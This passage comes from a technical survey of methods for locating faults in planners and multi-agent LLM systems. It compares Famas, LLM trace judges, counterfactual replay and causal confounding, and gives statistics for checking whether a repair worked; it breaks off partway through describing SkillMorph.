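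Kanwal and colleagues looked for faults more directly, in models that control robot arms. They divided the space around the arm into small cubes and scored each cube by how often the arm's tip passed through it in failed and successful runs. They compared 34 scoring formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts by four models to pick up an object. On average, the best formulas scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the best measure of unsteady motion and 50% for guessing. A developer can use a high-scoring cube to choose which part of a recording to watch, but the arm may pass through that cube only because it has already missed the object.

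It is less clear whether such lists help people. Pouget and colleagues cite one study in which programmers did not work through the list in order. They also cite a later, larger study in which a ranking tool helped professionals substantially, even when the ranking was mediocre.

### Famas

Famas, the tool by Ge and colleagues that turns agents' logs into events, uses those events to rank the actions in a failed run. Testing it requires failures whose origin somebody has already identified. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of such failures called Who&When, with 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The logs omit the agents' inputs. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and are usually much longer.

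Three experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They had to judge this largely by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. Each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Famas runs the failed task 20 more times and gives each action in the original run the score

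α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is Kulczynski2, except that a run in which the action occurs n times counts as 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of a run. This reduces the weight of routine actions, such as planning, that recur throughout most runs. The next two factors, β and γ, allow for agents that are rarely active. β is the action's share of all its agent's actions, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears. Finally, α = 1 + ln n / ln(1/0.9), where n is now the action's count in the failed run under investigation.

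In the published formula, the last factor multiplies an action's score by 7.6 if the action occurs twice in the failed run, while the β and γ factors together can at most quadruple it. This weighting suits Ge and colleagues' example, in which an agent searched the web with a poor description at step 3 and made the same mistake at step 21. But agents also retry actions after an earlier step has gone wrong, so a repeated action may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

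The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method named the right agent or action:

| Method | Agent, all 184 logs | Action, all 184 logs | Action, 126 short logs | Action, 58 Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log, knows the right answer | 54.6 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o reads step by step, knows the right answer | 35.0 | 19.7 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
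| Tarantula alone | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Ochiai alone | 54.4 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Kulczynski2 alone | 54.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 24.1 |
| Famas | 57.6 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that Famas beats every alternative, and it does in the totals, but its lead comes from the longer Magentic-One logs, where it found 24 of the 58 actions. On the short logs, it was less than five points better than random choice at finding the action, and slightly worse than GPT-4o reading step by step. Longer runs contain more actions that vary between attempts, which gives the formula more to compare.

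They also contain more repetition. When the researchers removed both adjustments for repeated actions, Famas found 43 actions across all the logs instead of 54. Plain Kulczynski2 found 39 in the same set of tests, so these adjustments account for most of the gain. The researchers compared settings on the same 184 logs they used for the main result, and the setting they report was among the best, so Famas may do somewhat worse on new failures.

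Tarantula's poor result has two likely causes. Some tasks had no successful runs, and the formula can't produce a meaningful ranking without them. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if the right action ranked first without a tie, but Tarantula gives a score of 1 to every action that appears only in failed runs. A developer willing to read five tied suspects would find it more useful than its 2.2% accuracy suggests.

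Famas took an average of 105 minutes per case, 38 for the short logs and 248 for the Magentic-One logs. Almost all of this time was spent rerunning the task and converting the logs, and calculating the scores took less than a minute. The experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, so Famas saves labour but takes longer. Fewer reruns would make it faster, and with five instead of 20 it still found 46 actions on average.

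The reruns repeat the whole task without changing any particular step. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the resulting correlations across runs from evidence obtained by intervention.

### AI judges of traces

A simpler approach is to give the log to a language model and ask it what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in several ways. When it read the whole log at once, it named the agent at fault in just over half of the cases but found the faulty step less often than random choice would. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it found the step more often but the agent less often. All the methods became less accurate as logs grew longer, and on the longest logs they almost never found the step.

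Across the Magentic-One logs, every judging method correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though many of its individual verdicts were wrong. That may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first. But a judge that usually blames the same agent will also get this right if that agent causes the most failures.

There is some evidence that judges tend to blame the action where a mistake becomes visible instead of the earlier action that caused it. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that browse the web or check results, though these agents were also among the most common true sources of failure. Such agents tend to act at the point where an earlier mistake first becomes visible. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*,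 call the problem "downstream contamination". In their example, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover, each of which looks worse than the click.

#### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs, with full inputs, in a benchmark called TraceElephant. The runs come from two multi-agent systems, Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The best judge that worked from the record alone could look up parts of it as needed. Given the right answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the answer, these figures were 59.1% and 26.1%. When it had the answer and could also rerun the system from a suspect step, they were 66.7% and 33.3%.

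In Magentic-One's runs, the judge located 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A judge that tends to select steps where the damage is visible would produce this pattern. Missing early mistakes is a problem for developers because most of Magentic-One's failures began early.

#### AgentLocate and SOAP

Xia and colleagues developed AgentLocate, in which a judge first names a suspect agent and step. The same model then re-examines the log under three other prompts, each time either agreeing or proposing an alternative, and these votes are weighted by stated confidence. The researchers used the results to train the judge further without needing the experts' labels.

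The AgentLocate experiments used half of Who&When for training and held-out logs for testing, without giving the judge the right answers. With the small model Qwen-7B, AgentLocate identified the agent at fault in 69.1% of the short logs and the faulty step in 38.1%. In the Magentic-One logs, the figures were 62.5% and 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 42 short logs and 24 Magentic-One logs, so 16.7% would mean four correct steps. When the same model read the Magentic-One logs one step at a time, it found the faulty step in 37.5%, or nine logs. A difference of five logs is weak evidence for choosing between the two ways of reading.

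SOAP, the method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses a language model's internal representation of each step to give high scores to steps that don't fit the usual patterns in a collection of failed runs. To counter downstream contamination, it then passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps that the step seems to depend on. On test logs from Who&When, it found 47.6% of the decisive steps in the short logs and 34.5% in the Magentic-One logs, again without access to the tasks' correct answers.

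### Which comparisons are fair

Famas found 29.4% of the decisive actions in Who&When, and the judge found 30.3% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant. These figures are hardly comparable, because TraceElephant's logs include the agents' inputs and its definition of the decisive step is different. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and another agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it at step 7. In Who&When the decisive error is at step 5, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. In TraceElephant it is at step 7, because the system could still have recovered until then.

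The comparison between Famas and the GPT-4o judges is fairer, since both used the same 184 logs and labels. But Famas also used 20 further runs of each task, and someone had to know which of them succeeded, which usually requires knowing the right answer. Famas should therefore be compared with the judges that were also given the right answer, the best of which found 19.7% of the actions. Counting across runs beat that judge on long logs, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the result doesn't show how Famas would compare with a judge that uses a current model.

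AgentLocate's figures cannot settle this. Its test covered only part of Who&When, and its judge had trained on other logs from the same collection and was not given the right answers. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues included Famas in their comparisons, though these are useful for choosing between judges. In the tests of SOAP, for example, all the methods worked on the same logs without the right answers. With Qwen3.5-9B, the best rival to SOAP found 39.7% of the steps in the short logs and 21.8% in the Magentic-One logs.

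The same method can produce very different figures when different teams test it. Chen and colleagues report that a judge reading the whole log at once, without the answer, found the faulty step in 23.1% of TraceElephant's Magentic-One failures. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report 5.8% for that method on half of the same logs, apparently with the same model, GPT-4o. The choice of logs and the way each team prepared them may explain some of the difference. A developer choosing a method would learn more from testing each candidate on thirty of their own labelled failures than from comparing published percentages.

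### Finding the fault by reading the code

One objection to ranking suspect actions by counting is that running a task 20 times wastes effort if a strong model can find the bug by reading the program.

The objection is right for short programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in 144 solutions to programming puzzles. They gave three current models the puzzle and the faulty code, but no way to run it. The models named the faulty statement in 98.2% to 99.9% of attempts. The researchers also rewrote the programs without changing what they did, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, to make it harder for the models to rely on memory. Accuracy was still 96.7% to 99.9%.

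Running the code helped a little. When the researchers encouraged the models to use a debugger, the two weaker models gained 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points on the rewritten programs, while the strongest stayed at 99.9%. The models also processed 15 to 27 times as much text. Without tools, the strongest model needed only about five seconds per program, so reading the code is a sensible first step whenever the code might contain the fault.

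These were favourable conditions, though. The original solutions typically had 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty. The models had an exact description of what the program should do and were told that it contained one bug. Agent systems often combine code spread over many files, incomplete specifications, and faults that involve several statements. Daxerer and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to any of these conditions.

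More basically, an agent can fail even if no line of its code is faulty. When the agent in Ge and colleagues' example searched with a poor description, the code that sent it to the search engine may have worked correctly, because the wording came from the language model. Reading the surrounding program doesn't reveal how often the model will produce a poor description or whether a bad search usually ruins the task. Reading can still uncover a misleading instruction or a broken tool, but it cannot replace counting what happens when the system runs.

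The two approaches can work together. *SemLoc* warns that a language model may propose rules about a program that are wrong or irrelevant to the fault, so it turns each proposed rule into a check that runs with the tests. It then ranks the code by which checks fail in failing runs and hold in passing ones. An agent's developer could similarly have a strong model read the instructions and a few failed logs and propose suspects, such as "searches that leave out the paper's title". Counting each suspect in runs the model has not seen would show whether it is more common in failures.

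## Moving from a statistical link to a cause

When a failure follows a recovery action unusually often, the action may be causing it, or the planner may be using the action mainly in situations where the failure was likely anyway. Statisticians call the second case confounding. A significance test can't distinguish the two cases, and collecting more runs only makes a misleading link look more certain.

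### A helpful repair that looks harmful

Suppose the invented fire-fighting planner has a repair that calls in a second bulldozer. Over many runs its plans break down 800 times, half of them in strong wind. The planner calls the second bulldozer for 400 of these breakdowns and uses other repairs for the rest. The developer then counts how often the fire goes on to cross the line:

| | After calling a second bulldozer | After other repairs |
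|---|---|---|
| All breakdowns | 200 of 400 (50%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |
| Strong wind | 192 of 320 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Light wind | 8 of 80 (10%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |

In either kind of wind, the fire crosses the line less often after the planner calls the second bulldozer. This repair looks harmful in the first row, where the counts for both kinds of wind are combined, and with G at 27, chance is not a plausible explanation for that link. The link arises because 80% of the repair's uses come in strong wind, when fires are hard to hold whatever the planner does.

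For a fair comparison, the developer can work out the failure rate each choice would have if the planner made it in all 800 breakdowns:

Second bulldozer: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Other repairs: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

So the repair prevents failures in 15% of breakdowns, although the raw counts suggested that it added failures in 18%.

This calculation is correct only if no difference other than wind matters between the two groups of breakdowns. If the planner also tends to call the second bulldozer when the fuel is dry, the developer has to split by dryness too, which is impossible if nobody logged it. Splitting also fails if the planner follows a strict rule, such as always calling the second bulldozer in strong wind and never in light wind, because each row then has only one filled cell and nothing to compare it with.

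The conditions used for splitting must also have held before the repair. For example, a swapped forecast might do harm by making the planner request help too late. A developer who compared only breakdowns in which help came equally late would miss that harm.

The pruning test in *Detecting Dependencies* was a partial split of this kind, based on which failure Substitute Projection repaired. Its result makes it less likely that one especially troublesome type of failure produced the whole link. But the traces contained neither the wind nor the speed of the fire, so splitting them could not separate the effect of the repair from the effect of a fast fire.

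### From a dependency to an explanation

The last three steps of failure recovery analysis (mapping, explaining and recommending) look for a cause inside the planner. Howe describes the mapping as leading to structures in the planner's knowledge base that the developer suspects are vulnerable to failure. The recommended redesigns may be to the planner or the recovery component, since Howe found that either can contain the bug.

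The link between Substitute Projection and Insufficient Progress can illustrate the steps, although it is not necessarily the link that Howe repaired in 1992, and the plan used here is invented. Suppose a stored plan forecasts the fire's spread, uses the forecast to choose a line for the bulldozers to dig, and then uses it again to set the envelope for their progress.

The repair changes the forecast, and the failure occurs when progress falls below the envelope. The developer looks for something in the plan that connects the repair to the failure, and finds that two steps share the forecast. Shared values are a well-known weak point in programs, because a change may reach one part of the program that uses the value but not another.

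A possible explanation is that when the planner substitutes a new forecast, it recalculates the envelope but keeps the line it chose under the old forecast. The bulldozers then have to dig the old line to a new timetable, and they fall behind. The developer could recommend that the repair also choose a new line, or that the planner stop using this repair once digging has started.

The developer can test an explanation this specific before changing anything. If the old line causes the failure, Insufficient Progress should be common when the planner substitutes a forecast after choosing the line, and no more common than usual when it substitutes one before. If the failure is equally common in both cases, the explanation is wrong, though the statistical link may still be real.

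#### The 1992 repair

The 1992 Phoenix repair came from taking one dependency through all four steps. Howe found that the repair removed one source of failure and reduced failures overall.

The second result matters because a change can remove one type of failure by turning it into another. If the planner stops work on a fire before the envelope is violated, Insufficient Progress no longer occurs, but the fire is still not put out. A fall in the total number of failures makes it less likely that this has happened.

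The repair is also better evidence for the explanation than a second significant G-test would have been, because Howe derived the change from the explanation and then observed its effect. It still does not prove the mechanism. In the invented plan, choosing a new line might help because the new line is usually shorter, even if the mismatch with the timetable never mattered. A developer who only wants fewer failures may not need to know why the repair worked, but the reason matters when they apply the same explanation to another part of the planner.

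#### How a weak model can support a wrong explanation

The second and third steps use the weak model, which supplies the list of vulnerable structures and rough knowledge of what each repair changes. Howe therefore says only that recovery actions "might have caused" later failures.

With a weak model, a determined developer can find a plausible causal path from almost any repair to almost any failure, because the steps of a plan share vehicles, forecasts, fuel and time. Suppose a developer would find a plausible explanation for 90% of the links that are causal, but also for 60% of those that aren't. If they initially thought a link had a 50% chance of being causal, finding an explanation should raise their estimate only to 60%. An explanation is stronger evidence when the model would have ruled out a similar one for most other pairs of events.

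The list of vulnerable structures also comes largely from bugs the developers have seen before, which steers them towards familiar faults. They may remember that two bulldozers once got in each other's way on a narrow road. That would seem to explain the misleading link to the second bulldozer, and the obvious recommendation would be to stop calling it. Nothing in the weak model contradicts this. If they did so and the other repairs performed as they do in the table, the fire would cross the line after 50% of breakdowns instead of the current 41%.

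### Removing an action and running again

An intervention can expose such a mistake. *More Complex Dependencies* (Howe, 1996) proposes removing one of the planner's available actions, collecting new traces, and comparing their dependencies with the earlier ones, a method known as an ablation or lesion study. Howe suggested it for future work, partly as a way to study long chains of events. There are too many possible chains to test them all, but removing an action removes every chain that contains it.

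Deciding when the action is available has a big advantage over counting, because the developer's decision can't depend on the wind. If both batches of runs use tasks drawn in the same way, strong wind, dry fuel and anything else that nobody logged will be about equally common in each.

An ablation compares an action with whatever the planner does instead, though, so it doesn't measure the action's effect on its own. A mediocre repair will seem valuable if the only alternative is terrible, and for some failures the planner may have no alternative. The developer should record which actions replaced the missing one.

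Comparing sets of dependencies, as Howe proposed, can also mislead. A link can disappear from the second set merely because its G fell from just above the threshold to just below it. The sets from three versions of Phoenix already overlapped very little after small modifications, so it would be hard to attribute a new difference to the missing action. Directly comparing how often the planner fails with and without the action avoids this problem, but shows less about which interactions have changed.

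Testing each action requires a new batch of runs. If a batch took 1,144 runs, as in the earlier example of a rare failure, testing eight recovery actions would take more than 9,000. Dependency detection saves most of this work if only one or two of the actions are suspected.

Another option is to leave every action in place but have the planner choose at random among the repairs that suit the current failure. This removes the link between wind and choice of repair, and one batch of runs provides evidence about all the repairs. In some runs the planner will use a repair it would normally avoid, which is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable with real bulldozers.

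### Replaying a run with one change

An ablation shows whether an action tends to do harm over many runs. To find out what went wrong in one run, a developer can go back to a chosen point, change or remove one event, and let the system continue from there. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) calls this counterfactual replay and describes it as the standard tool for agents built from language models. The developer must restore the state at that point, including the files, web pages and messages the agents could see.

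Because a language model's output varies, a run that succeeds once after an edit might have succeeded on a second try without it. The developer therefore also needs some replays from the same point without the edit. If all five edited replays succeed and all five unedited ones fail, chance would produce a split that favourable to the edit in one of 252 cases. If four edited replays succeed and one unedited replay does, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 10% of the time.

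The result also depends on which change the developer makes. Suppose an agent booking a room looks up the date of a meeting and gets the wrong one. If the developer deletes the lookup, the agent has no date and the run still fails, so the lookup seems not to matter. But the run succeeds if the developer corrects the date. Cha and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat their measurements as effects of a chosen intervention rather than as the one true location of a cause.

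Changing one event at a time can also miss the causes of a failure when there are two and each is sufficient on its own. If the agent has the wrong date and has also picked a room that is closed for repairs, it still fails when only one mistake is corrected. A developer who tests only single changes would wrongly conclude that neither mistake caused the failure.

#### Which events deserve a replay

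Testing three possible changes to each event in a 50-event run would take 150 replays, and more if each were repeated to allow for chance. Cha and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict which events would have a large effect, so that a developer can use a few replays on the events most likely to be informative.

The program turns the trace into a graph, with events as nodes and the flow of messages and information between them as connections. It then calculates 13 features of each event, including how central the event is in the graph, whether the agents disagreed, how long information from the event stayed in memory, and how uncertain the model seemed. A set of small decision trees combines the features into a score. Scoring takes milliseconds and requires no replay or language model calls.

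To train and test the program, the researchers needed the right answers, which they obtained by removing events and replaying. They measured an event's effect as

Δ(t) = change in outcome + λₛ × change in state + λₗ × change in the path taken

where the two λs are fixed weights. An event can therefore have a large effect without changing whether the run succeeds, as when an agent reaches the same wrong answer by another route. A high score marks an event as influential, which is a reason to replay it but not evidence that it caused the failure.

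The tests covered 163,815 events in 37 groups of traces, made mostly from public collections of questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. The researchers let each method pick five events per trace and measured the share of the most influential ones that it found:

| Method | Share found | Replays per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Last five events | 29% | 0 |
| Five random events | 45% | 0 |
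| Five most central events | 65% | 0 |
| Simple weighted sum of the features | 73% | 0 |
| Decision trees, on groups not used in training | 93% | 0 |
| Replaying selected candidates | 91% | 11.8 |

The poor result for the last five events is consistent with evidence that judges that blame late steps often miss the origin of a failure. The trees improved most where the decisive event had few connections. In traces of programming tasks that used tools, the trees found all the influential events and the weighted sum found none.

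The 93% was calculated separately from most of the other rows, and it exceeds the 89% that Cha and colleagues list as an upper bound in the earlier calculation, so its lead over active replay means little. The task was also easier than finding a single mistake in a long log, since about 42% of all events counted as having a large effect. The program is "zero replay" only once it is trained. Producing the training data requires replaying many traces, although the results on unseen groups suggest that these traces can come from other kinds of task.

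### Diagnosis with stronger models

A developer with a fuller model of the planner or its environment can sometimes work out where a fault is from one failed run, without searching for a statistical link.

#### A planner with a model of itself

*Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* (Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1991) describes a chess planner that contained an explicit model of its own workings. The idea came from diagnosing electronic circuits, where a program predicts what a working circuit would do and traces any discrepancy back to a component. The planner recorded the assumptions behind each prediction. When a prediction failed, it searched those assumptions for the false one.

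In their main example, the opponent advances a pawn by one square, which opens a line of attack from a bishop to the planner's rook. The planner doesn't detect the threat, captures the pawn with its knight, and loses the rook. It had predicted that capturing the pawn was worth more than blocking any threat. That prediction depended on the assumption that it had detected every threat, which depended on two sets of rules. Threat rules describe what an attack looks like, and focus rules limit where on the board the planner looks for new attacks.

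Either set of rules could have been at fault, so the planner ran an experiment on itself, applying all its threat rules to the whole board and ignoring the focus rules. It detected the attack on the rook, which showed that the threat rules were adequate and the focus rules were too narrow. The planner then learned a new focus rule that let it detect such attacks whichever pieces were involved. This is also an intervention, but here the researchers' program used the self-model to determine exactly which component to switch off and what each possible result would mean.

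When a prediction that needed several assumptions fails, at least one of them must be false. If any one of the assumptions would have been enough, all of them must be false. In 1990, Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues applied this reasoning to a chess fork, in which one black pawn attacks a white rook and a white knight at once and White can save only the rook. The planner had expected to block every threat. According to its model, it would carry out a defence if, at some moment before the deadline, that defence was on its list of plans and had the highest priority.

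No such moment had occurred, and under the model, there were three ways to create one. The planner could start the defence earlier, delay the capture by putting the opponent in check, or give the knight priority over the rook. Only the first was possible in that position, and it required detecting the threat earlier. The planner therefore concluded that it should look for forks further ahead.

These are a few worked cases in chess, where the rules are fixed and known, so when a prediction fails, some assumption must have been wrong. In Phoenix, a bulldozer may be late because the wind changed, even if the forecast was reasonable. The method also can't trace a failure to a component that the self-model leaves out.

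Planners built from language models lack the record of reasons that this diagnosis depends on. They can write out their reasoning, but the written explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so tracing back through it may lead to a step that had no effect on the answer.

#### Decisions that made failure unavoidable

The developer of a learned policy may want to know which decision made an avoidable failure unavoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues defined a bug as a state from which another policy would do better, but left this question open. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) answers it for safety, in environments where an action can have several possible results.

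In one driving example, a policy accelerates towards a wall. The state 27 steps earlier, in which the car turned a corner, counts as a bug because a better policy could have kept the car safe from there. But turning the corner may have been the right decision.

To find the wrong one, Jain and colleagues define the value of a policy π in a state s as

V^π(s) = 1 if s is a forbidden state, such as a crash

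V^π(s) = 0 if s is a goal and not forbidden

V^π(s) = the highest V^π(s′) among the possible next states s′, otherwise

A value of 1 means that the policy may reach a forbidden state. V*(s) is the lowest value that any policy can achieve, so V*(s) = 0 means that some policy is certain to stay safe. A decision is a fault if V* is 0 before it and 1 after at least one of its possible results, meaning that the car could have guaranteed its safety before the decision but might not be able to afterwards.

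Their program starts from an unsafe run and works backwards, searching at each state for a policy that would be safe from there. It stores its findings about each state so that later searches can reuse them. One run can contain several faults. A car may take a reckless turn, stay in the safe region by luck, and then make a second mistake that ends in a crash. The first decision was still a fault, although it did not cause this crash.

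The program can also restrict the search to policies that differ from the original in at most r decisions along any run. If it finds a safe policy with r = 1, changing at most one decision per run is enough to prevent the failure from that state.

In the experiments, the program often found safe alternatives very quickly. Confirming a fault is harder because it also requires proving that no safe policy exists from one of the possible results. Setting r to 1, which limits the search to one change, led to fewer very long searches, but a failed search under this limit shows only that one change was not enough.

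A safe alternative may also be useless for the original task. The definition doesn't require the new policy to reach the goal, so a car that stays parked forever counts as safe. And because safety must hold for every possible result, the analysis may find no faults if the environment is hostile enough. If a fire could always turn and trap a bulldozer, no state would be safe, so driving into the flames would not count as a fault.

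#### Checking each step of a language model's plan

Some tasks have rules that a program can check at every step. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use such a program to diagnose plans written by language models for mazes and puzzles. (This is William Cohen, not the Paul Cohen who worked on Phoenix.)

The program simulates the plan from the start and stops at the first action that breaks a rule, such as walking through a wall. An illegal move leaves no defined state for the next action to start from, so later errors may be consequences of the first. The program then works out the correct answer for that step. If the model went wrong at cell (3,4), the correction might be that the only legal moves there are north and south. Kumar and Cohen add this example to the model's instructions and repeat the process on more practice problems.

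The test used DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, on an 8 by 8 grid divided into two rooms. With corrections from 60 practice problems, 89% of the model's plans obeyed the rules, and all of these reached the goal. Without the corrections, 40% obeyed the rules and 33% reached the goal. The best alternative, which generated five answers and took the most common, produced plans that obeyed the rules 59% of the time. Showing the model 20,000 characters of complete solutions led to only 9% success, compared with 89% for about 2,000 characters of corrections.

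This improvement on new problems is evidence about why the errors occurred as well as where. The model received a full map of the grid in every case, so it did not lack the information. The results fit Kumar and Cohen's suggestion that the model failed to use the map reliably and that reminders about single steps helped. The experiment applied all the corrections at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

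The decisive mistake can also come before the first illegal step. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a player can legally push a box into a corner where it can never be moved again, and only later attempt something illegal. In several of the tasks, the program can therefore also look for the first legal but inefficient move, which requires an algorithm that can compute the best plan. The program needs the algorithm's answers only while collecting corrections. Some of these answers can be wrong, since corrections from a less reliable source still helped, though not as much.

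#### The extra knowledge each method needs

Removing an action or replaying a run requires control over the planner and its environment, but no fuller model of either. The other methods need knowledge that Phoenix's developers mostly lacked:

| Method | Knowledge that a weak model lacks | What this would mean in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| A planner with a self-model | How each component should work, and the assumptions behind every prediction | Exact rules for making forecasts, setting envelopes and choosing repairs, with a way to tell a bad forecast from bad luck |
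| Fault analysis of a policy | Every possible result of every action, and an exact definition of failure | Every way in which the fire and the other agents could change from one moment to the next |
| Step-by-step checking | Which actions are allowed in each state, and the right answer where the planner goes wrong | A program that could tell whether a bulldozer should have dug, refuelled or retreated at any moment |

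A dependency can show a developer which small part of the system is worth modelling exactly, so the developer doesn't have to model the whole system that way. For the link between Substitute Projection and Insufficient Progress, the developer could write precise rules for how forecasts, lines and envelopes depend on one another, and leave out the fire and the other agents. These rules would settle whether a new forecast can leave an old line in place. The developer would still have to run the planner to learn how often that makes a bulldozer late.

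## Checking a repair and estimating the remaining failure rate

After a repair, developers need to know whether the planner fails less often than before, and how often it still fails. Suppose the invented fire-fighting planner failed in 60 of 200 runs before a repair and in 40 of 200 after it, so its failure rate fell from 30% to 20%. The standard error of this 10-point drop, which measures how much the drop would vary by chance if the developers repeated the comparison, is

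√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) = 0.043

The 95% interval for the drop in failure rate extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed drop, from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The repair probably helped, but the true drop could be as small as a fifth of the observed one or nearly twice as large. With the same percentages but only 50 runs per version, the interval would range from a 7-point rise in the failure rate to a 27-point drop.

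Even 200 runs per version is rather few. If the true failure rates are 30% and 20%, a comparison with that many runs has only about a 64% chance of ruling out "no change". Raising that chance to 80% takes about 290 runs per version.

### Using the same tasks for both versions

Developers can learn more from the same number of runs by giving both versions the same 200 tasks. Suppose both versions fail on 35 tasks, only the old one fails on 25, and only the new one fails on 5. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the interval narrows to about 5 to 15 points because differences in difficulty between two sets of tasks no longer add to the variation. McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, ignores the tasks on which the versions agree. If each of the other 30 tasks were equally likely to favour either version, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000.

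*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare two modes of agents that repair software. It notes that the test treats each outcome as fixed, although an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The researchers therefore repeated some runs to see how much the results varied.

In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the scores from an unchanged agent's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new version that scores two or three points higher on a single pass may therefore be no better. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose its most likely output, did not remove the variation.

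Repeated runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. This is lower than 290 mainly because the estimate assumes that developers already know the old rate. A suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. *AgentAssay* therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail, and uses a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In its experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The stopping rule has to be part of the test from the start, because developers who run an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first significant result will approve too many useless repairs.

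### Fresh tasks and new kinds of failure

Fresh tasks, drawn in the same way as the originals, are a better test of a repair than the tasks that failed. If every run has a 30% chance of failing, whatever the task, about 42 of the 60 failed tasks will succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Developers may also have fitted the repair to the details of those 60 tasks.

Developers also need fresh runs when they try several repairs and keep the best, because that repair may have scored well partly by luck. If they test ten useless repairs in 200 runs each, and the planner's true failure rate stays at 30%, the best-looking repair will show a failure rate of about 25% on average.

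A lower total can also hide a new problem. The 60 failures before the repair and the 40 after it might break down like this:

| What ended the run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ran out of time | 38 | 9 |
| A bulldozer ran out of fuel | 14 | 13 |
| The fire trapped a bulldozer | 8 | 18 |

The rise in trapped bulldozers would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so it is not significant after correcting for the three kinds of failure checked. The developers should still investigate it, because a trapped bulldozer is far worse than a late one.

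In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that average success rates count a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a database as one failure each. They score the frequency and severity of harmful actions separately, and leave both out of their overall reliability score so that good average performance cannot hide a rare disaster. They also measure whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts and copes with small changes, such as a reworded request. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

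### Old traces after a change

The dependencies in the three versions of Phoenix overlapped very little, so reusing traces collected before a repair to save work may be unreliable. Successive versions apparently shared more dependencies than the first and last did, which led Howe to suggest that the overlap shrinks as the modifications grow. If so, developers could use the overlap to measure how much a change had altered a planner's behaviour, or how similar two environments are for the same planner.

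Some of the difference may have come from chance rather than the modifications. If each real link had a 50% chance of reaching significance in any batch of traces, only about half of the real links found in one batch from an unchanged planner would be found again in a second batch, along with an even smaller share of the false alarms. Developers can allow for this by collecting two batches from the same version and using their overlap as the baseline. Howe does not report such a comparison.

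A dependency found in an old version is only a candidate to test in the new one. Old traces are still useful as a record of the old failure rate and as a source of tasks that once caused trouble. *AgentAssay* recommends using recorded traces for some checks, such as whether an agent broke a rule, because this requires no new runs. But a trace only records the behaviour of the version that produced it, so it can't show whether a later repair worked.

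### SkillMorph

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (October 2026) presents SkillMorph, a system that automates a cycle much like Howe's. SkillMorph repairs "skills", packages of written instructions, reference documents and scripts that a language-model agent reads before a specialised task. The agent reads each document as a whole, so nobody can observe which sentence it followed. SkillMorph therefore starts from the agent's actions and works back to the text that may have prompted them.

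One of the skills explains how to build servers that let AI models use an application's functions. In one task, the agent loaded a document through one database connection and searched for it through another. Each connection had its own database, so the second database was empty. In another task, the agent ended its own test by shutting the server down, so it never noticed that the server kept running after a client disconnected. Both times, the agent had read the same reference file, which had no rule for either situation. SkillMorph added the missing rules and matching checks to the file, and a testing procedure to the skill's main instructions. With the original skill, the agent had produced both faults in a third task, which SkillMorph had not used for the revision. The agent completed that task with the revised skill.

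Each cycle has these steps:

1. The agent attempts every task three times. A language model converts the logs into standard actions and the states before and after them.
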